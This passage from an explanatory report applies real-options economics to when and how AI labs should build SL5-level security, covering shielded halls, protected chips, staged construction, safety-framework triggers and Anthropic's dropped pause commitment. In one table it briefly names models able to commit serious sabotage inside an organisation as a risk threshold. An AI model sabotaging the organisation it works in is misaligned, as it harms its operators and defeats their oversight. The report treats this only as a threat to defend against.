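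A lab with some time before the deadline can look for a cheaper shield. The 1980 engineers also priced a design of thinner steel sheets, fastened with pins and sealed with sprayed zinc, at about half the cost of the welded one. They had no experimental evidence that it would work and recommended testing it. A test room costs little compared with a whole hall, but the results are useful only if they arrive before the lab has to finalize its plans.

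### When to buy protection early and when to repair

Shielding is an extreme case because adding it later is so disruptive. For many other defences, a firm can wait to see what attackers do and then respond. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a model of this choice, the iterated weakest link, which they first published in 2009. The links in their model are the different ways into one system, whereas the links in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation were different firms.

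The defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5 per cent per round, and can buy one defence against each of 25 possible threats. It knows what the defences cost but can only estimate how much each attack would cost the attacker. The cheapest attack has an expected cost of $15,000, and each further one costs $1,000 more. The attacker knows the true costs and takes the cheapest open route, but only if the attack is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender then sees which route the attacker used and can close it before the next round.

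The uncertainty, σ, is how far the true cost of an attack may lie from its expected cost. If σ is zero, the defender should block 11 threats, because exactly 11 cost the attacker $25,000 or less. The return on security spending is then 51.5 per cent, which implies that the 11 defences cost about $16,500 a round and prevent a loss of $25,000. The table compares a defender that can buy only at the start with one that can add defences later.

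| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys only at the start: best number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys only at the start: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Can add later: best number of early defences | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Can add later: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Can add later: return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

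A defender with only one chance to buy adds an extra defence as a margin of safety when it is slightly uncertain. When it is very uncertain, it buys nothing, because blocking enough threats to be safe would cost more than the attacks. If the defender can add defences later, early protection becomes worthwhile again, though it buys less of it. At σ = 1, this defender suffers more attacks than one that buys only at the start, but earns a higher return because it wastes less on unnecessary defences.

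British banks saw this pattern when they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as they expected, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose much faster than they had forecast. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments.

Böhme and Moore's result changes if every later upgrade has a cost that the defender can't recover. In the 2009 version, they set this reconfiguration cost at 2.5 per cent of the asset's value, or $25,000, the same as the loss from one successful attack. At σ = 4, the best number of early defences rises from 7 to 9, because the defender expects to upgrade later and buys two more defences at the start to pay for fewer upgrades.

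At σ = 8, the best number falls from 3 to 0. The defender knows so little about the attacker's costs that its early purchases are partly guesses, and the attacker keeps finding routes left open. Closing each route costs as much as an attack, so a long series of upgrades is no longer worth the money. The defender does better to accept the attacks and spend nothing, much like a defender that can buy only at the start.

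The right amount of early protection therefore differs between types of security. A lab can start with software rules for the most likely threats and respond to what it finds, because changing those rules costs little. Buildings are expensive to change, so a lab should include more protection from the start than it expects to need. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to software engineering, where a firm must also decide how much security work to do before a product is in use.

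The advice to leave an asset undefended under great uncertainty applies poorly to AI labs. In the economic model, an attack costs 2.5 per cent of the asset's value and the defender continues to the next round, whereas a single theft of model weights may do most of the harm at once. A lab in that position should consider holding the AI model back instead of leaving it undefended. A lab might not notice a real theft, but it can hire testers to play the attacker. The draft SL5 standard builds on US government controls that already call for regular tests of whether data can be smuggled out.

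Böhme and Moore note that their model leaves out the public costs of insecurity. In their model, a firm may rationally underinvest even if it bears all the losses itself, so the harm to others that IAPS describes is another reason to expect too little protection.

### Chip replacement as a repeated choice

A lab has one deadline for a building's design, but it buys new AI chips regularly, and each purchase is another chance to get better security. Suppose, for illustration, that chips for a hall cost 2,000 and last four years, and that a version with stronger protection costs 200 more. If the lab buys the ordinary version and needs the protected one two years later, it has to replace chips with two years of use left. If that use is worth 1,000 and the lab can sell the old chips for 600, it loses 400 and still pays the extra 200. Buying the protected version at the start is worth the extra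 cost if the chance of having to replace the chips is above about one in three.

If the lab can wait until the chips are due for replacement, the protected version costs only the extra 200. The price of the old chips then no longer matters, but the wait may leave a model exposed or unused for up to two years. Lower resale values strengthen the case for buying protected chips at the start. Pindyck observes that even nearly new computers usually sell for well below their purchase price, though a shortage of AI chips may keep their resale prices higher.

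A lab that replaces a quarter of its chips every year has more flexibility than one that replaces them all at once. The draft SL5 standard requires protected chips only inside the Weight Enclaves, so the first lab could put its newest chips there and use the older ones for less sensitive work. This works less well if training a single protected model takes most of the lab's chips.

These opportunities have value only if suitable chips are on sale, and chip makers decide most of a chip's protections years in advance. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, protects a model without relying on the host computer's main processor. Its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, provides part of this protection by checking that approved operations run only in an approved order. This suggests the missing features are feasible, though a research design is far from a product.

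A lab spends very little to ask for a feature, and it can use a protected chip for ordinary work if it never needs the protection. The chip maker takes most of the risk because it can't recover the cost of designing a feature that nobody buys, so it also has a reason to wait. Pindyck describes a similar problem in which firms that can learn from each other's investments may all wait, so that nobody invests. The SL5 Task Force includes both chip makers and lab executives, so the labs can state their demand together there.

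A shortage of AI processors often leads new data centres to choose less suitable ones with weaker isolation between users or programs, according to an analysis reported by SecurityWeek. A lab that accepts such chips may then keep them for years.

### Leasing, selling and reusing secure space

In the example so far, the invented lab loses almost everything it spent on a site it turned out not to need. In practice, it can recover some of the money. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (Abel and Eberly, 1996) models a firm that can sell its equipment, but for less than it paid. The firm should buy more when the return on extra equipment rises above an upper limit, sell some when it falls below a lower limit, and do nothing in between. If the purchase and resale prices are the same, the two limits meet and the firm gains nothing by waiting. If the firm can't sell at all, the model becomes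 the standard one with irreversible investment.

The invented lab with a six-month lead time gains 240 by waiting, because it may learn that a design for 600 will be enough. Suppose it could build now and, if the threshold capability turned out to be far away, sell the site for 800 and build the later design. Its total cost in that case would be 800 instead of 1,000, which would lower the expected cost of starting now from 1,000 to 880. The option value of waiting would halve to 120, and waiting would stop being worthwhile at a lead time of about 13 months instead of 14. A resale value below 600 would make no difference, because the lab would do better to keep the site.

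A secure site is unlikely to sell for 80 per cent of its cost. Pindyck explains why with the example of a steel mill, which a firm can sell only to other steel companies. If the price of steel falls, the mill is worth less to all of them, so being able to sell it helps little. News that AI progress has slowed would reach every lab at about the same time, and few would then want to buy a shielded hall.

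Buyers also can't easily check the quality of used equipment, so they offer a price based on average quality, and owners of good equipment don't want to sell. This "lemons" problem is probably severe for secure rooms, because a buyer would have to trust that the previous owner's contractors had left no gap in the shielding and no listening device in the walls. Government agencies and defence companies need secure rooms too, and their demand doesn't depend on AI progress. But the draft lets a lab's own security chief approve its rooms, so an agency would probably want to inspect them again.

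The best use for an unneeded secure site may be the lab's own ordinary computing. If the lab would have built a data centre of that size anyway, it loses only the extra cost of security. The next table gives rough judgements of what a lab could recover from each part.

| Spending | What the lab can recover | What could make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Land with a power supply | Most of it, through sale or ordinary use | Very little |
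| Building without shielding | Much of it, while ordinary computing needs the space | Heavier chips that need more power and cooling |
| Shielding in walls and floors | Almost nothing | Stricter rules or a different layout |
| Shielded racks | Their use in another building | A change in the shielding that racks need |
| Protected chips | Their use or sale as ordinary chips | Newer chips, within a few years |

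Leasing is another way to keep a commitment reversible. In Pindyck's example, a firm may enter a market that will earn it 11.1 in the first period and either nothing or 44.4 in the second, with equal odds. If it has to pay the whole cost up front, it can afford at most 33.3, or 16.7 per period. If it pays a fee each period and can stop after the first, it can afford up to 22.2 per period, a third more. A lab that isn't sure how long it will need a site can similarly justify paying more per year for a lease it can end early.

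Airlines can lease planes cheaply because the owner can easily lease a plane to someone else. Ordinary data halls are also easy to lease again while demand is strong, but shielded halls aren't. A landlord who might not recover the investment would probably ask for a long contract or a large upfront payment, which puts the sunk cost back on the lab. Leasing also brings the landlord's staff and systems closer to the weights. The draft doesn't specify how separate the power and cooling for secure areas must be, so a lab's lease in a shared building might later turn out to break the rules.

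A lab could lease an ordinary hall and buy movable protection, such as shielded racks. Racks alone wouldn't meet the draft standard, which also requires shielding around the room. But they would be a reasonable choice for a lab that wants some protection soon and doesn't yet know where its permanent secure site will be.

### Building the wrong site

A site may also lose value because the lab built it to the wrong design. The open question in the draft that most affects layout is whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against the most capable states. If nobody can, a lab that wants to train a very large model probably needs one very large site.

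Much of the industry is moving in the other direction. According to Analysys Mason's *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (2026), operators combine several sites into one virtual cluster, partly to run training jobs too large for any one campus. This also lets them build wherever power is cheap. A lab that does this could end up with several secure sites that can't work together on its most important models.

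Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative way to train across several sites without fast links between them. Each site would do a day of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and couriers would carry the updates between sites on encrypted disks. Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of a frontier model, so a lab can't yet plan its buildings around it.

Suppose a lab can build three linked sites for 1,000, one large site for 1,300, or one medium-sized site with spare land and power for 1,100. If the links can't be secured, enlarging one of the three linked sites would cost another 900, while enlarging the medium-sized site would cost 400. The best choice depends on the chance that the links can't be secured.

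| Chance that links can't be secured | Three linked sites | One large site | Medium site with room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090 | 1,300 | 1,140 |
| 33% | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,233 |
| 60% | 1,540 | 1,300 | 1,340 |

The medium site is best if the chance is between 20 and 50 per cent. It is never the cheapest choice in hindsight, since a lab that knew the answer would build either the three linked sites or the large one, but it limits the loss from being wrong. The medium site only works if the lab secures the spare land and power at the start, because a neighbour or another customer may take them later.

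If the chance is one in three, a lab that knew the answer today would expect to pay 1,100 instead of 1,233, so the answer is worth 133 to it. That would fund a lot of research on encrypted links and on training with disks. All labs that plan to train across several sites face the same question, so they could share the cost. The answer would be worth most to those that haven't yet fixed the size and location of their next site.

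## Committing in stages

A lab can choose an option between building everything and building nothing, such as the medium-sized site with spare land. Under staged commitment, it pays first for the slow early steps and decides on the rest later. Paying for each stage gives the lab the right, but not the obligation, to start the next one. Economists call this a compound option, because it is an option to acquire another option. Majd and Pindyck's factory is one example, since paying each instalment gave the firm the right to pay the next.

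The finance scholar Robert Geske published a pricing formula for compound options in 1979. It needs the volatility of an underlying asset, and nobody knows that figure for the security of an AI lab. A lab can work backwards from the last decision instead. For each piece of news it might receive, it finds the cheaper way to go on, and then it averages over the news:

cost of staging = K₁ + E[ min(cost of finishing, cost of stopping) ]

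Here K₁ is the price of the first stage, and E is the average over the possible news. The cost of stopping includes the cost of whatever the lab has to build later instead.

### The invented lab in two stages

For the invented lab with a two-year lead time, the site costs 1,000 and a year of exposure costs 4,000. (All figures are illustrative, and costs are in millions of dollars, undiscounted.) The lab's models have a 0.4 probability of reaching the threshold capability in year 2. After one year, the lab learns when they will reach it. If that date is much later, a better design will cost 600.

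Suppose the lab can split the work. A first stage costs 150 of the 1,000 and takes a year, and the remaining work takes another year.

| Plan | Cost if the threshold arrives in year 2 | Cost if it arrives much later | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait a year | 5,000 | 600 | 2,360 |
| Buy the first stage, then decide | 1,000 | 750 | 850 |

Staging costs the same as starting everything now if the threshold arrives early, and less if it arrives late. The lab should therefore prefer staging to starting everything now, however likely it thinks an early arrival is. Staging is also better than waiting if the chance of an early arrival is above about 3.6 per cent.

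The first stage is worth buying for up to 400, the difference between the 1,000 cost of the whole site and the 600 cost of the later design. If it costs more than that, finishing the site costs less than 600, so the lab would finish it whatever it learned and would gain nothing by staging. The limit is higher if some of the first-stage work is useful for either design. If land and power from the first stage save 100 on the later design, the expected cost of staging falls from 850 to 790.

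These results depend heavily on the second year's work taking only a year. It could take longer, because a lab that stages the work can't overlap the steps as much as one that starts everything at once. The table shows the expected cost of staging if the remaining work takes longer than planned, while starting everything now would still take two years.

| Remaining work after the first stage | Model exposed until the site opens | Model held back, at 1,000 a year |
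|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 850 | 850 |
| 13 months | 983 | 883 |
| 15 months | 1,250 | 950 |
| 18 months | 1,650 | 1,050 |
| 24 months | 2,450 | 1,250 |

If the lab leaves its model exposed, an overrun of about five weeks makes staging worse than starting everything now. If it holds the model back, the overrun can reach four and a half months before staging becomes the worse choice. In the last row, the first stage saves no time, and the lab would have done better to wait and keep its 150.

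A five-week margin is very small for construction. Using the earlier building times, converting an existing building takes 12 months and installation and testing take another three, so a lab that leaves the whole conversion for the second year finishes three months late. It can avoid the delay by starting the conversion before the news arrives. If that adds 150 to the first stage, staging costs 940, still slightly less than 1,000.

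### Reviewing each stage before paying for the next

The lab also learns from the first stage how good its plans are. Herath and Herath (2008) argued in *Investments in Information Security* that earlier work on real options in security had concentrated on how much to spend and how to configure intrusion detection systems. They added learning and a postaudit, a review of whether an investment has delivered what the firm expected. In their Bayesian model, a firm starts with an estimate and revises it as results come in. They applied the model to real data on e-mail and spam.

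A lab could use the same method on its building schedule. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the remaining work will take 12 months and a 30 per cent chance that it will take 18. Halfway through the first stage, the lab has to meet a milestone, such as approval of the shielding design. It has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the milestone on time if the work will take 12 months, and a 30 per cent chance if the work will take 18.

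The chance of the long schedule falls to 14 per cent if the lab meets the milestone and rises to 60 per cent if it misses. An 18-month schedule would add an expected 800 in exposure, so the lab should keep waiting for news about the arrival date only if the chance of the long schedule is below about 19 per cent. It therefore waits if it has met the milestone. If it has missed, it orders the rest at once, and the site still opens within two years.

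Without the review, staging would cost 1,090, so the lab should start everything now for 1,000. With the review, staging costs about 975. The saving is small, but the review costs almost nothing.

This method suits spam because spam arrives every day and a firm can count it. A lab can't count the thefts its first stage has prevented, but it can review costs, delays, the work its researchers lose to isolation, and the results of tests by hired attackers. These are what it most needs to know before paying for the second stage.

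### What the SL5 Task Force wants labs to do first

The SL5 Task Force's strategy is a compound option. A lab that does the slow steps early keeps the option to activate SL5 within six months without committing to it yet.

The group's published targets for activation differ. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page gives three to six months, while its staff profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three. The difference matters a lot to a lab that recognises the threshold only when its models reach it. If exposure is 4,000 a year, activating in one month instead of six would avoid about 1,670 of it.

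The next table separates the work a lab would do early from the work it could leave uncommitted. This division is a judgement based on the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Part | First stage | Left uncommitted |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Land, power, fences and guarded areas | Further halls |
| Building | Layout and shielding for one hall | Shielded racks |
| Chips | Requests to chip makers for security features | Large orders of protected chips |
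| Network | Trials in an isolated environment, measurement of outgoing data | Moving protected models and their researchers onto it |
| Staff | A vetting process and a vetted core team | Escorts and two-person rules for all work |
| Suppliers | A list of suppliers, security terms in contracts | Inspection of each delivery |

A lab that wants to activate SL5 in six months can't leave the shielded hall in the right-hand column, because nobody builds or converts one that fast. Its first stage must therefore include much of the construction and will probably cost far more than 15 per cent of the total. On the invented lab's figures, that stage may well cost more than 400, so the plan would save little or nothing on construction.

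Staging would still save the cost of working in isolation, which can be larger than the interest on the site. In the example used for the deadline rule, a lab that works in isolation from the opening date should open the site by the 10.5th percentile of its forecast. If the lab can use the hall for ordinary computing and isolate it only when its models reach the threshold, it pays only interest on the site until then, and should have the site ready by about the 3rd percentile. That is about seven months earlier for a forecast centred four years away with a standard deviation of one year. Staging is therefore a reason to start construction sooner and delay isolation.

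This works only if the lab can use the hall normally in the meantime and has six months' warning of the arrival. The Task Force still has to show that activation in six months is possible. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a notice from the research training programme MATS, says that the Task Force will build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier labs and that labs are expected to need the technology within one to two years.

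Anthropic has gone through a small first stage. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that, besides building prototype environments, it had listed the controls it would need and had started adding them to its working systems. It plans to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. In a related project, it began signing all the output its models send within the company, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. A first stage can therefore be useful even if the second never follows. Anthropic has since added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

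### When to start the second stage

A lab needs a rule for when to exercise its option, and the obvious place to look for one is the safety frameworks in which labs say what they will do when their models reach certain abilities. Painter (2025), policy director at METR, which has advised many of the companies, described the idea in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. A lab names abilities that it isn't yet ready to handle and the safeguards it would need, and it stops if those safeguards aren't ready. Painter said that up to 20 companies had agreed to write such policies. He thought the rules had led companies to hire more security staff, because managers could see that security might one day delay their next model.

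Anthropic distinguishes between what it will do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its present protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
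| Commit serious sabotage inside an organisation that relies on them | Publish assessments of the risk | Restricted access, code review and monitoring |
| Automate AI research | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

Other companies promised less. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* found in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for a comparable threshold.

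Anthropic ties the security in the right-hand column to the ability itself, not to a point some months before it. This makes little difference for a safeguard that a lab can switch on in a week, but a lab that waits for the ability before starting a building will finish it one lead time too late.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, did include a margin. It asked for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, between a tested model and the next threshold. The warning this gives depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor g a year, a buffer of b lasts

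months of warning = 12 · ln(b) / ln(g)

An example in Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold growth a year for normal progress and 81-fold for progress at double speed. A sixfold buffer then gives about ten months of warning at normal speed and five at double speed. The table shows the buffer a lab would need for different lead times.

| Warning needed | Buffer at normal speed | Buffer at double speed |
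|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3× | 9× |
| 12 months | 9× | 81× |
| 24 months | 81× | 6,561× |

A buffer of 81 times is hardly usable because nobody can say what a model trained with 81 times the effective compute will be able to do. Even the sixfold buffer proved too hard to establish. In an October 2024 review of its first year with the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict one confidently. It removed the requirement and moved from full assessments every three months to every six. A six-month gap can use up most of a ten-month warning.

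Short lead times are the best answer to this problem. At normal speed, a lab that can activate SL5 in six months needs only a threefold buffer. Anthropic has also suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. A lab could start each stage at a different one of these thresholds. For automated research, Painter suggested that labs might have to watch how much they use AI in their own work, because models were outgrowing the available tests.

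The costs determine how cautious the trigger should be. Suppose the staged lab's forecast after one year is right with probability a, and a wrong forecast of "late" leads to a year of exposure. Staging then costs 2,600 − 1,750a, which is less than 1,000 only if the forecast is right more than 91 per cent of the time. But if the trigger goes off in every early case and half of the late ones, staging costs 925. The lab should therefore make the second stage its default and stop only on strong evidence that the threshold is far away.

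### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

A trigger works only if the lab acts on it, and the best evidence on whether labs do comes from Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. From 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that commitment and changed SL4 from a requirement to a recommendation for the industry.

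Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, and further studies took so long that stronger models were out before they finished, which left Anthropic with a weak case for persuading others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

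Critics saw this as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some observers now considered labs' safety commitments worthless. In a second post, Mowshowitz argued that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, because Anthropic itself decides whether its safety argument is good enough.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive. They point out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, since the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to one that a company will not follow,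 but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

On either reading, a lab that plans to pay for its second stage later should allow for the chance that it won't. Anthropic kept its promise where the cost was reasonable, introducing the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and maintaining them since, but it withdrew the promise before the expensive part fell due. Painter had predicted a year earlier that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because others were doing so. We can't tell from one company's decision how often labs will withdraw such promises.

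Even a small chance of delay can matter. Suppose that, after news of an early arrival, the invented lab might put off the second stage for a year, at a cost of 4,000 in exposure. If the probability of this delay is above about 9 per cent, staging costs more than starting everything now, which costs 1,000. Staging therefore suits a lab that can bind itself to act on the news; otherwise it is safer to spend the money at the start.

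### Keeping the second stage from lapsing

A cheap first stage can make this worse, because managers can use a design, a plot of land and a vetting office to assure the board and the public indefinitely that the lab is preparing for SL5. As a remedy, the lab could set aside the 850 for the second stage at the outset and require its board to approve any decision *not* to go ahead. Williams and Freund suggest similar commitments for Anthropic, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys very capable models. Such commitments are easier to keep than a promise to pause, and outsiders can check them.

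Readiness also decays. Vetted people leave, and the lab has to keep screening the others. Chips age, and the requirements may change. The invented lab gains 150 by staging instead of building everything at once, so upkeep of more than 150 before the news arrives would cancel the gain. A lab can limit the decay by buying land and power first and leaving vetting and hardware until nearer the date. It can also keep the first stage in use. Nevo proposes that pilot facilities run sensitive work for government clients and, in an emergency, house a model that is found to be dangerous only after training. Regular trial activations would show whether six months is still realistic.

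The hardest objection is that rivals may not slow down too. Suppose a year of protection is worth 1,500 to the lab and 4,000 to society. The second stage costs 850, and isolation slows the lab's research at a cost of 300 if its rivals also isolate their models, or 1,000 if they don't. If the rivals isolate too, the lab pays 1,150 in total and goes ahead. If they don't, it would pay 1,850 for protection worth 1,500 to it, so it stops, although society would gain a net 2,150 if it continued. Having finished the first stage doesn't change this, because that lowers the remaining construction cost but not the cost of slower research.

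In this example, a government could get the lab to continue by paying slightly more than 350 towards the second stage, or by requiring the same security of every lab, which would cost the public nothing. Nevo argues for public money on similar grounds. He would have the government own the full-scale secure sites and run them with industry, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He also stresses that developing the means to reach SL5 doesn't by itself slow AI progress. That is true of most of the first stage, but the second stage does slow a lab down, so a common rule is needed there.

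Anthropic still has two conditional promises that would complement such a rule. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. In either case, a lab that has finished its first stage would have to delay for months instead of years, which makes both promises much easier to keep. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish options for how governments could influence the pace of AI development, or to explain why it has not.

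### The same argument for governments

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, applies similar reasoning to regulation. It assumes that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that governments take years to build the capacity for it. It concludes that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and quickly build the expertise, information channels and legal powers they need to regulate well. Binding rules are the second stage.

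Some of their proposals would also help labs with security. They want the US government to write detailed voluntary standards for physical and computer security throughout the AI supply chain, and to make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Defense Department already does for its suppliers. They also want secure channels through which intelligence agencies can warn labs. They note that theft takes options away from governments too, because delaying the release of a dangerous model achieves little once a foreign power has a copy.

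Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this capacity. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is worth paying for, because so much depends on the transition. Applied to every measure, this argument would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping. It also considers only money. Governments and labs compete for the same few people who understand both AI and high security, so a poorly chosen measure can delay a better one. Under a limit like the invented lab's 400, the buyer has to consider which later options a first stage really keeps open.

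The danger after the first stage also differs, because a lab that has prepared may never act, while a government with new powers may use them too readily. To guard against this second danger, Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected bodies and leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, since a government could turn them against its critics. Most of their measures, such as testing models, protecting whistleblowers and hiring experts, would be hard for a government to abuse.
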